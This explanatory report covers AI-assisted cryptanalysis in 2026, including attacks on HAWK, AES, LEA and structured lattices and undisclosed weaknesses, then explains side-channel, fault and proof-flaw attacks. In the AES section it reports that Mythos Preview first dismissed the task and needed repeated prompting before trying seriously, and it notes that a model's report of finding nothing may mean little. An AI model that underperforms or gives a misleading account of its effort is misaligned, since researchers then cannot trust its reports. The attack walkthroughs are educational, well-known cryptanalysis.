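The attack on HAWK, like those behind earlier failures, exploited structure that designers had added for efficiency. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack depends on this structure and does not solve the general problem of recognising a disguised lattice. The attack does not carry over to Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme, and Straznickas and Weis identify number systems in which it fails.

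### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 encrypts a block of data by applying a scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. In the same July announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on seven rounds, which dated from 2013.

In the 2013 method, the attacker prepares a huge table of possible intermediate states, then works back from ciphertexts and looks for a match. Before each lookup, the attacker guesses nine bytes of key material. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint of the intermediate state that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try its 256 possible values. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further shortcuts the running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

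That figure overstates the improvement, because the attacker also needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the same key, which would take more than a million years at 10^18 messages a second. Since the attacker would spend longer collecting data than computing, a faster computation alone hardly helps. A variant that balances data collection and computation reaches 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack, so the overall gain is a factor of about 6.5. The full seven-round attack has never been run, and it does not affect the ten-round cipher that people use.

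Anthropic spent about $100,000 on this result too, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to prompt the model several times before it made a serious attempt.

Less famous ciphers fared worse. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps, but Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Two Claude models also used only two queries to break the full version of SpoC, an encryption scheme that never became a deployed standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that the greatest danger comes from ciphers like these, which have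 stayed unbroken partly because few experts examined them.

### Larger RSA numbers

People have also used AI coding agents to set factoring records, without any new mathematical idea. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260. Scientific American reported at the time that Lu seemed to have used no AI, although Devin had given conflicting accounts. According to a reference in *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), Lu used the number field sieve with software developed with Devin, and the computation took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor. The same month, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-896, a 270-digit number named for its length in bits, had also been factored.

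The two records continue the gradual weakening of RSA, but neither threatens keys of the usual size. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key as long as RSA-260 would be about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary shared-key cipher. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 617-digit key would take about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260 and 35 billion times as much as RSA-896. On Lu's equipment, it would take more than a trillion processor-years.

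### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It also counts the satisfying assignments, and it works for conditions of any fixed length. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then published an elementary one of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were theirs, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore possible constructions.

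The hypothesis fails because the fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the fraction is about 1.05 when n is 1,000, so the formula gives no saving over trying all 2^n assignments. The fraction is still about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

The actual algorithm starts to help only on even larger formulas than this suggests. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) uses the algorithm's parameters to calculate when it stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. An improved version in an appendix does so for formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, since the observable universe contains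 only about 2^266 atoms.

Even if the algorithm were practical, using it to break a cipher could take longer than trying every key. A 3-SAT formula that describes a cipher needs variables for the cipher's intermediate steps as well as for the key. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key turns into a formula with 10,000 variables. An algorithm that took only 2^(n/50) steps would need 2^200 steps to solve it, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for other NP problems in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For example, the algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow also notes that the many results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true.

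The refutation has still had some effect on cryptographic theory. The cryptographers' panel CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

A month later, on 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems much closer to deployed cryptography. It solves certain problems on module lattices, including some structured versions of learning with errors (LWE). Module lattices are the structured lattices used in ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA.

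A module lattice has a degree n, which is the size of each block in the matrix that defines it, and a rank k, which is the number of blocks in each row. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has degree 256 and rank 2, which gives 512 dimensions. CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), leaving out polynomial factors. If k is fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. Earlier attacks gained almost no speed from the lattice's structure, and cryptographers had expected the running time to grow much faster with n.

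The formula alone doesn't show how many operations it takes to break a real key, because the O in the exponent hides a constant. With n = 256, the attack would take 2^64 operations if the constant were 1, which is alarmingly few, but 2^128 if it were 2 and 2^1,024 if it were 16. CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it really needs. They found that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break ML-KEM-512. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations than that.

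The standards also add security by increasing the rank k while keeping n at 256. ML-KEM-1024, for example, has k = 4. The new algorithm makes increasing n much less effective, but k appears in the exponent of its running time. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the sizes of the errors and the modulus can also decide whether an attack works, and that Anthropic's own paper calls the attack impractical for both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

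CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the resources it needs at the sizes in use. It recommends that users choose the highest security level their applications can support. It also advises them to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources than this attack requires. Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

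Anthropic's researchers found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. The quantum algorithm appeared in one of four papers, and The Record reported in December 2026, in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. CIRG says that these findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography based on unstructured lattices and are meaningful evidence that such systems resist quantum computers. The support includes theorems about how lattice problems are related, which will remain true whatever future models discover, and failed searches for attacks, which may only show that the model wasn't good enough. Unstructured lattices also need much larger keys than structured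 ones.

| Target | How the difficulty grows | Cost at real or proposed sizes |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Still exponential, but in about half the dimension | From 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 |
| AES-128 | Not applicable, because the key size is fixed | No change for the full ten rounds |
| RSA | No change | No change for 617-digit keys |
| 3-SAT | From exponential to slightly less | No change for any formula a computer can store |
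| Module lattices, with a quantum computer | Quasi-polynomial at fixed rank | No change for ML-KEM or ML-DSA |

Only the HAWK attack made a full-size scheme easier to break, and the difficulty of breaking that scheme still grows exponentially. The two results that changed how difficulty grows have not affected any key in use. Such results can still become practical, as similar results did for discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields.

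### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The companies were not publishing the discoveries, and the agencies did not consider them "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies supported the faster move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

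NIST (2026) said in its own statement the next day that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but wanted cryptographers to reconsider how long older encryption would stay adequate. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to be referring only to the published lattice papers.

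Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Together, the official statements answer some of the main questions.

| Question | Official answer by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Are they bugs in software? | No, they are in the underlying mathematics |
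| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they related to the November lattice papers? | No |
| Which schemes do they affect? | Withheld |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Withheld |
| What would an attack cost? | Withheld |
| How and exactly when did the companies find them? | Withheld |

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) suspects that the companies found a way for ordinary computers to break 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections that haven't yet moved to post-quantum cryptography. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms it hasn't approved, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones, but named 3,072-bit RSA as an acceptable stopgap. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, argues that a new quantum algorithm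 would be no great threat without a sudden advance in quantum computers, which the NSA didn't mention.

The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin report that none of the listed algorithms had been approved for national security systems, so the NSA might have written the same list without knowing of any new attack. The NSA also did not say the algorithms were broken. Soghoian collected several other hints, which conflict. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he considered reliable that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

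*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 3 December 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That is still true in the sense that nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on a deployed cipher. But two rival companies now say they separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both also now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which would be an expensive step to take over a minor theoretical flaw. By comparison, in June President Trump had given organisations until 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems and until 2031 to replace digital signatures.

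### How much should a failed AI search count?

The 2026 results can make the surviving conjectures seem either less safe or safer than before. They can seem less safe because human searches turned out to be less thorough than people assumed. HAWK survived two years of expert review and then lost much of its security margin in 60 hours. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, which cryptographers have studied since 1985, even decades of public attack offered less assurance than they seemed to. Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company builds on hash functions, argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) that structured lattices are especially exposed because AI is good at spotting patterns. Searching is also cheap enough now that a company can spend $100,000 on each of a hundred schemes and publish or exploit whatever it finds.

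On the other hand, every scheme that survives an AI attack has passed a test that didn't exist two years ago. Anthropic's models have found no practical weakness in full AES or in ML-KEM. Valsorda finds the November lattice result reassuring because it suggests that the companies are attacking the new standards and that this result is the best they have found.

Both arguments can be right, and the formula for failed searches shows how they combine. In the earlier example, people had a 90 per cent chance of finding a fast attack if one existed, and their failure lowered the probability that one exists from 50 to 9 per cent. If an AI system with a 50 per cent chance of finding an attack that people had missed also fails, the probability falls to 5 per cent.

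But suppose the discoveries of 2026 show that the human search had only a 30 per cent chance of success. Then the probability that an attack exists should have been 41 per cent after that search, and the AI system's failure to find one lowers it only to 26 per cent. The scheme therefore deserves less trust than people gave it before, even though it has passed an extra test. To bring the probability back down to 9 per cent, the AI search would need about an 86 per cent chance of finding an attack that people had missed.

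Nobody outside the companies can currently estimate that chance. A model's report that it found nothing may mean little, as the first AES runs showed. The model may also be much better at some kinds of search than others. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES both completed lines of work that people had started, and van Gent thinks the HAWK work was missing only one modest step. Ducas considers that final step easier than finding the right direction. If this is typical, a failed AI search is good evidence that no attack is a small step from published work, but weaker evidence that there are none further from it.

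CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic has described a few of its experiments on other ciphers, but the companies' joint statement does not give these details for the searches that led to the secret discoveries.

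## How do side channels and faulty code defeat a sound scheme?

Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they are withholding are in the mathematics, but attackers often don't need to break the mathematics. A security proof describes a function that turns inputs into outputs. The device that computes the function also takes time, draws power, returns error messages and sometimes makes mistakes, and any of these can reveal the key.

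The proof can't rule out timing attacks, because a reduction has to give the adversary everything it expects to see. If that includes how long each decryption took, the reduction can't supply realistic times, since they depend on a secret key it doesn't have. The proof is still valid, but it covers only adversaries that don't use timings.

### Timing

The standard demonstration is Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. RSA and Diffie–Hellman, a way of agreeing on a shared key that relies on discrete logarithms, both require a device to compute y^x modulo n, where x is secret and an eavesdropper may know y and n. The simplest program starts with 1 and goes through the binary digits of x, multiplying by y at each 1 and squaring the result between digits. If x is 13, or 1101 in binary, the program produces y, y², y³, y⁶, y¹² and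 y¹³. It skips the multiplication by y at the 0, so an exponent with more 1s takes longer.

From the total time alone, Eve can learn little more than the number of 1s, which a huge number of keys share. Kocher got the rest from slight variations in how long each multiplication takes, which depend on the numbers involved. Eve can often work out those numbers. Suppose she already knows that x begins with 11. For each y she has seen, she can compute y⁶, the value the device holds at that point. If the next digit is 1, the device multiplies y⁶ by y, and she can calculate how long this should take. She subtracts that time from the measured total for each y. The totals become less spread out if the device did the multiplication, because she has removed one source of variation, and more spread out if it didn't, because she has subtracted unrelated numbers.

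Eve then moves on to the next digit with the same measurements. If she guesses wrong, her later predictions soon stop matching, so she can go back and correct the mistake. Kocher tested the principle on a 120 MHz Pentium, with software that handled two binary digits at a time. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Even with so little variation, 250 timings were enough to tell the right guess from a wrong one in 88 per cent of trials. A 256-bit exponent has 2^256 possible values, but Eve only has to choose among four possibilities for each of 128 pairs of digits.

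Random delays are a poor defence, because Eve can average them out. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough to break a device whose running times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second would slow every operation by several seconds and raise the number of timings needed to only 10 million. Kocher recommended blinding instead. The device multiplies y by a secret random number before the computation, so Eve no longer knows which numbers it is multiplying, and cancels the effect afterwards. Blinding slows the device only slightly, but Kocher acknowledged that it "does not provably prevent timing attacks".

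### Error messages

A server can also leak a message one yes-or-no answer at a time. In the version of RSA that web servers used in the 1990s, the sender put a 0 byte, a 2 byte and random padding before each message, then encrypted the result. The server returned an error if what it decrypted lacked this format. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed how to decrypt messages using only whether the server returned an error.

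RSA encrypts m as m^e modulo n, where e is public. If Eve multiplies a recorded ciphertext by s^e, for any number s she likes, she gets an encryption of ms, even though she doesn't know m. She sends this to the server, which usually returns an error. When it doesn't, she knows that the product begins with the right pattern, which means that

2B ≤ ms mod n < 3B,

where B is 256^(k−2) and k is the length of n in bytes. Each success narrows the range of possible values for m, and in the last phase of the attack it cuts the range roughly in half. By choosing each s in the light of earlier answers, Eve can recover m with about a million messages for a 1,024-bit key.

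Cryptographers already knew that plain RSA fails the chosen-ciphertext game, in which the adversary may ask for decryptions. Bleichenbacher's attack exploited this weakness in practice, though many had considered it theoretical because no sensible server decrypts messages for strangers and sends back the results. The attack needs only one bit about each result, and servers running SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections, revealed that bit.

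The obvious fix is to respond the same way whether or not the format is right, but programmers have found this hard to do. *The ROBOT Attack* reported that slight variations of the attack still worked on many web servers 19 years later. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) attacked several implementations using only the time they took to decrypt.

### A timing leak in code for the new standard

Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, was designed with both kinds of attack in mind. After decrypting a ciphertext, the recipient encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one that arrived. If they differ, the recipient outputs a random-looking key instead of an error, so an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts learns nothing from the reply. The official reference code was also written to be constant-time, meaning that no secret affects which instructions run or which memory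 addresses they use.

But Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found in *KyberSlash* that the code still leaked through division. It divided secret numbers by 3,329, Kyber's modulus. A compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, usually replaces division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which is faster and on most processors takes the same time for every input. But if the programmer asks for compact code, a common compiler generally uses the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than for others. Kocher had warned about both division instructions and compiler optimisations in 1996.

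One of the two leaks was in the re-encryption step, which protects against altered ciphertexts. Eve sends ciphertexts whose decryption depends on a small part of the secret key, and she learns the result from how long it takes to re-encrypt. Bernstein and colleagues recovered a Kyber key this way on a common microcontroller within four minutes in all ten experiments. They also recovered a key through the other leak, in the decryption step, on a Raspberry Pi 2 within two to four hours, again in all ten experiments.

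The flaw didn't make the lattice problem behind Kyber any easier, and maintainers of the affected libraries quickly fixed the code. According to Wiz's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-9763-4f94-gfch*, the flaw doesn't affect typical web connections, which use a fresh key each time. The attack can't work there because it needs thousands of decryptions under one key.

### Leaks from the processor

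Constant-time code is supposed to take the same time whatever the secret is, but whether it does also depends on the processor. Many processors adjust their clock speed according to their power use, which depends partly on the data. Bernstein and colleagues note that this turns differences in power use into differences in time. In June 2022 the Hertzbleed attack used this effect to extract SIKE keys from constant-time code by timing a server's replies. Castryck and Decru broke the SIKE scheme itself about six weeks later.

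GoFetch, published in 2024, exploits a feature of some Apple chips that predicts what data a program will need next. The feature inspects values in memory, and when one looks like a memory address, it fetches whatever is stored there. The attacker chooses inputs so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right. Another program on the same machine can then detect whether the fetch happened. The researchers recovered keys from constant-time versions of RSA, Diffie–Hellman, Kyber and the signature scheme that became ML-DSA. The programmers had followed the rules for constant-time code, but those rules relied on the assumption that a processor treats data as an address only when the program tells it to.

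### Power and faults

An attacker who can hold a device, such as a bank card or a stolen phone, can measure its power consumption as well as its timing. Kocher (1998) announced attacks based on the power consumption of smartcards. All of the many cards tested were vulnerable, and Kocher did not believe that any on the market was immune. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full method in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). They pointed out that designers often assume a closed and reliable computing environment, whereas real chips leak information about what they are doing.

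The attack on DES, the older US encryption standard, recovers the key a small piece at a time. Eve records the card's power consumption during many encryptions. One part of the last round uses only six bits of the key, so she tries all 64 possibilities. For each one, she predicts a single bit inside the chip for every encryption, sorts the recordings into two groups by that bit, and averages each group. The averages look alike for a wrong guess, which sorts the recordings more or less at random, but for the right guess they differ at the moment when the chip handles the predicted bit. Eve repeats this for all eight such parts, which takes 512 guesses and reveals 48 of the 56 key bits. She can find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations. About 1,000 encryptions were enough, according to *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis* (1999).

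Attackers can also make a chip miscalculate, for example by disturbing its power supply. To sign a message m with RSA, a device computes m^d modulo N, where d is secret, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power e. Many devices save time by computing the signature separately modulo each of N's two prime factors and combining the results. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton reported in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (1997) that a single wrong signature from such a device can reveal the factors.

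For example, let N be 1649, which is 17 × 97, and let e be 5. The correct signature on the message 2 is 1035, because 1035^5 leaves remainder 2 when divided by N. The device computes the signature as 15 modulo 17 and 65 modulo 97, then combines these to get 1035. Suppose a fault turns the 65 into 66. The combined result is now 66, and 66^5 leaves remainder 1175. The difference between 1175 and the message is 1173, which is a multiple of 17, because the device got that half of the calculation right, but not of 97. Eve computes the greatest common divisor of 1173 and 1649, which is 17, and has factored N. The device can prevent this by checking each signature before releasing it.

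### Predictable random numbers

A scheme's security guarantee doesn't hold if the device running it can't choose its key at random. On 13 May 2008 the Linux distribution Debian announced, in Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, that its version of the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL had been producing predictable random numbers. A Debian maintainer had changed code that was causing warnings in a testing tool, which removed nearly all the randomness from the generator's seed. That left only a few tens of thousands of likely keys, so an attacker could list them all.

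Fixing the software did not replace the keys it had already made. Hanno Böck found in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) that many organisations were still signing their email with these keys. Böck's presentation *badkeys* reports that they made up around 0.25 per cent of email-signing keys in early 2024, and that the affected domains included Cisco and Oracle.

Debian's mistake was in one package, but an internet-wide survey found the same kind of failure in products from 55 manufacturers. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues collected public keys from 12.8 million hosts using TLS, the successor to SSL, and 10.2 million using SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

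| Finding | TLS hosts | SSH hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a key with another host in an apparently vulnerable way | at least 5.57% | at least 9.60% |
| Had a private key that the researchers could compute | 0.50% | 1.06% |

Most of the shared TLS keys were manufacturers' defaults that the owners had never changed. The researchers computed the private TLS keys by finding RSA keys that had a prime in common. If two devices pick the same prime by accident, their RSA keys might be 17 × 97 = 1649 and 17 × 101 = 1717. Each number may be hard to factor alone, but their greatest common divisor is 17, which Euclid's algorithm finds almost at once. The algorithm takes about 15 microseconds on two 1,024-bit keys, which are longer than any RSA number factored by September 2026. Heninger and colleagues compared some 11 million keys with one another in 1.3 hours for about $5.

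Nearly all the SSH keys they computed belonged to a different scheme, DSA, which needs a fresh random number for each signature. If a device uses the same number to sign two different messages, simple algebra reveals its private key.

Most of the vulnerable devices were routers, firewalls and similar equipment, which often generate their keys when first switched on, before they have gathered enough unpredictable data. The researchers reproduced the problem in Linux and mainly blamed the implementations, not RSA or DSA. Several manufacturers issued advisories, and Linux developers fixed the flaw in Linux. But *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, a 2016 follow-up by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, found that the problem had not gone away.

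### What goes wrong most often

Famous attacks don't show how common each kind of failure is, so Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities recorded in a public database between January 2011 and May 2014. They found that 83 per cent were in applications, usually because a programmer had misused a cryptographic library or had not used one at all, and only 17 per cent were in the libraries themselves.

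| What went wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data not encrypted | 79 |
| Signatures or certificates not checked properly | 74 |
| Weak or obsolete algorithm | 37 |
| Weak keys, or keys written into the program | 34 |
| Poor random numbers | 25 |
| Side channels | 15 |
| Mistake in the encryption code | 5 |

Only the 37 cases of weak algorithms have much to do with failed hardness assumptions. They involved old algorithms such as DES and MD5, whose weaknesses were already public. One of the certificate failures came from a duplicated line of code in Apple's software, which made phones and computers skip a signature check for more than a year.

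Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, instead counted every kind of vulnerability, but only in cryptographic libraries. They examined 312 in eight libraries from 2010 to 2020. About 27 per cent of those with a recorded cause were cryptographic errors, while 37 per cent were memory-handling errors. Among the most severe vulnerabilities, cryptographic errors made up only 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the scoring system. One of the memory errors was Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's private memory. Lazar and colleagues had left it out because it wasn't a cryptographic mistake.

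*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) reports that memory errors caused or worsened 48 per cent of vulnerabilities in libraries written in C and C++. Across all libraries, 27.5 per cent of vulnerabilities were errors of cryptographic design or implementation, and another 19.4 per cent were side channels. In the three libraries with usable dates, the typical flaw was open to attack for just over four years before a fix appeared.

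These figures depend heavily on what people report. The database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL but only one for BoringSSL, Google's version of the same code, although Blessing and colleagues confirmed that BoringSSL had many more. The figures also don't show that mathematical failures matter less, because a vulnerability database counts flaws in particular products. A fast factoring algorithm might add only a few entries while breaking every product that uses RSA. The studies do show that an attacker who wants a particular victim's data will often find an easier route than breaking the mathematics.

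### Proving the code correct

Testing can miss mistakes in cryptographic code for years. Lazar and colleagues describe a bug in several password programs that appeared only with characters outside the basic English set. The standard tests missed it because they used only English letters and digits. The same kind of bug turned up repeatedly over two decades.

Some libraries therefore come with computer-checked proofs about the code itself. Firefox has used code from one of them, HACL*, since 2017, and Chrome uses verified arithmetic from another, Fiat-Crypto. The HACL* proofs show that the code computes what its mathematical specification requires on every input, never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and doesn't let secrets influence its branches or memory addresses. Such proofs use no hardness assumption, and for the code they cover, they rule out bugs like Heartbleed and arithmetic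 errors that tests miss.

Such proofs still assume that the specification is right, that the compiler preserves what has been proved, and that the processor behaves as modeled. A proof that secrets don't affect branches or memory addresses would not have caught KyberSlash, because its leak came from a division, which involves neither. Bernstein and colleagues propose extending formal verification to forbid instructions whose running time varies with secret data. They also adapted a testing tool to look for such instructions, ran it on more than 1,000 implementations, and found further potential leaks. Neither method would help against a processor like those in GoFetch, whose timing depends on data in ways the programmer doesn't know about.

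Verified software can still have bugs, usually where the proofs depend on something unverified. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the verified code, such as the operating system or the tools that checked the proofs. In November 2025 Valsorda reported that libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified components, produced wrong ML-DSA keys and signatures on some ARM machines. The mistake was in handwritten code that replaced a processor instruction, and the proofs assumed this code was correct. Lazar and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the failures they studied were in applications, and a perfect library would have prevented few of those.

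### Adding leakage to the game

Cryptographers have also tried to account for side channels in security proofs. In 2004 Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a theory of devices that leak. They assumed that only computation leaks information, so a device may leak data it is working on but not data it is only storing.

Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak used this idea in 2008 to design a cipher that generates its pad in rounds. In each round of their version of the security game, the adversary picks any efficiently computable function L with an output of at most ℓ bits and receives L(S), where S is the part of the secret state that the device uses in that round. The cipher keeps changing its state, so what leaks in one round is of little use in later ones. If the underlying hardness assumption is true, no efficient adversary can tell the future pad from random bits, even after many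 rounds of leakage. The guarantee covers every side channel that stays within the limits on L, including those nobody has discovered.

The same year, Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that the assumption about storage was unsafe. Ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and longer when cold, so a thief can restart a laptop and read out its encryption keys. In 2009 Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan responded with a model where the adversary can learn any function of the entire secret key, as long as the output is short. They proved that Regev's lattice encryption remains secure in this model, under a suitable version of the LWE assumption.

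A limit on the number of leaked bits also describes real measurements poorly. A power recording with 10,000 eight-bit samples contains 80,000 bits, hundreds of times as many as a 128-bit key, although most of them are noise. Other models therefore limit how much each measurement reveals. They support a common defence called masking, in which a device splits every secret bit into several random shares whose ⊕ is the original bit. With three shares, any two reveal nothing about the original bit, as in a one-time pad.

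Suppose a single measurement lets Eve guess an unmasked bit correctly 55 per cent of the time. Her advantage, the probability of a right guess minus that of a wrong one, is 0.1, and she needs roughly 1/0.1², or 100, measurements to be reasonably sure of the bit. If the device splits the bit into three shares and each leaks this much, she has to combine three guesses. Her advantage falls to 0.1³, or 0.001, and she needs about a million measurements. Each extra share multiplies the number of measurements by 100, while the device's workload grows much more slowly.

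This calculation assumes that the noise in the three measurements is independent and that the shares don't interact inside the chip. But neighbouring wires can influence each other, and a brief electrical glitch can combine two shares before the circuit settles. Either effect may give Eve the original bit with far fewer measurements. Whether the assumptions hold depends on the chip, so engineers have to measure each design. They can test only with the instruments and methods they have, and an attacker may have better ones.

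## What can be wrong with a security proof itself?

A security proof can mislead even when the hardness assumption is true and the code and hardware follow the design exactly. The proof may contain a mistake, or define security in a way that leaves out something attackers can do. It may also treat a hash function as perfectly random, or guarantee much less security than the key size suggests.

### A standard with a mistaken proof

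Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a very fast method called OCB2, with a proof that it was secure if the underlying block cipher, such as AES, was secure. OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. In autumn 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who has seen one suitable message and its encryption can forge another with certainty, no matter which block cipher is used.

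OCB2 splits a message into blocks and combines each block with a secret mask, using ⊕, before applying the block cipher E. The masks a, b and so on depend on the key and on a number that the sender uses only once. Every block except the last gets its mask again after encryption. For the last block, OCB2 encrypts the block's length and uses the result as a pad. Let v be the block that encodes the length of a full block, and suppose Eve sees the encryption of a two-block message that she knows to be v followed by m. The ciphertext is

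C₁ = a ⊕ E(a ⊕ v) and C₂ = m ⊕ E(b ⊕ v).

Each ciphertext also carries a tag, which the recipient uses to check that nobody has changed it. For a message x of one full block, the correct tag is E(a ⊕ b ⊕ x). The attack goes as follows:

1. Eve sends Bob the single block C₁ ⊕ v with the tag m ⊕ C₂, and reuses the number from the original message.
2. Bob treats this block as the last one, so he computes the pad E(a ⊕ v), which equals C₁ ⊕ a. Removing it leaves the message a ⊕ v.
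3. Bob computes the correct tag for that message, E(a ⊕ b ⊕ a ⊕ v). The two copies of a cancel, leaving E(b ⊕ v), which equals m ⊕ C₂. The tag matches, and Bob accepts the forgery.

The forged message is meaningless, but if Eve learns what Bob decrypted, she can work out the mask a and use it to forge messages of her choice. Within three weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata showed how to decrypt other people's messages too.

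Minematsu and Inoue (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, trace the attack to a gap between two halves of Rogaway's proof. One half showed that the masked cipher looks random as long as the attacker never gets the same mask used both with and without the second masking. The other showed that OCB2 would be secure if its masked cipher were perfectly random. Combining the two requires OCB2 to always obey the rule about masks, but Eve can break that rule by making Bob treat Alice's first block as a last block. The 2004 paper covered this step with a brief remark about intuition.

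Masking the last block's pad on both sides repairs the scheme with one extra ⊕ operation, and the proof then works. The attack doesn't affect the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3. But the flaw had stood for 14 years, and Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". By the time *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the attacks, OCB2 was being removed from the international standards.

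Mistakes in published proofs are common, though few have such drastic consequences. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists ten notable examples, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. In six of the ten, at least seven years passed before anyone pointed out the flaw in print.

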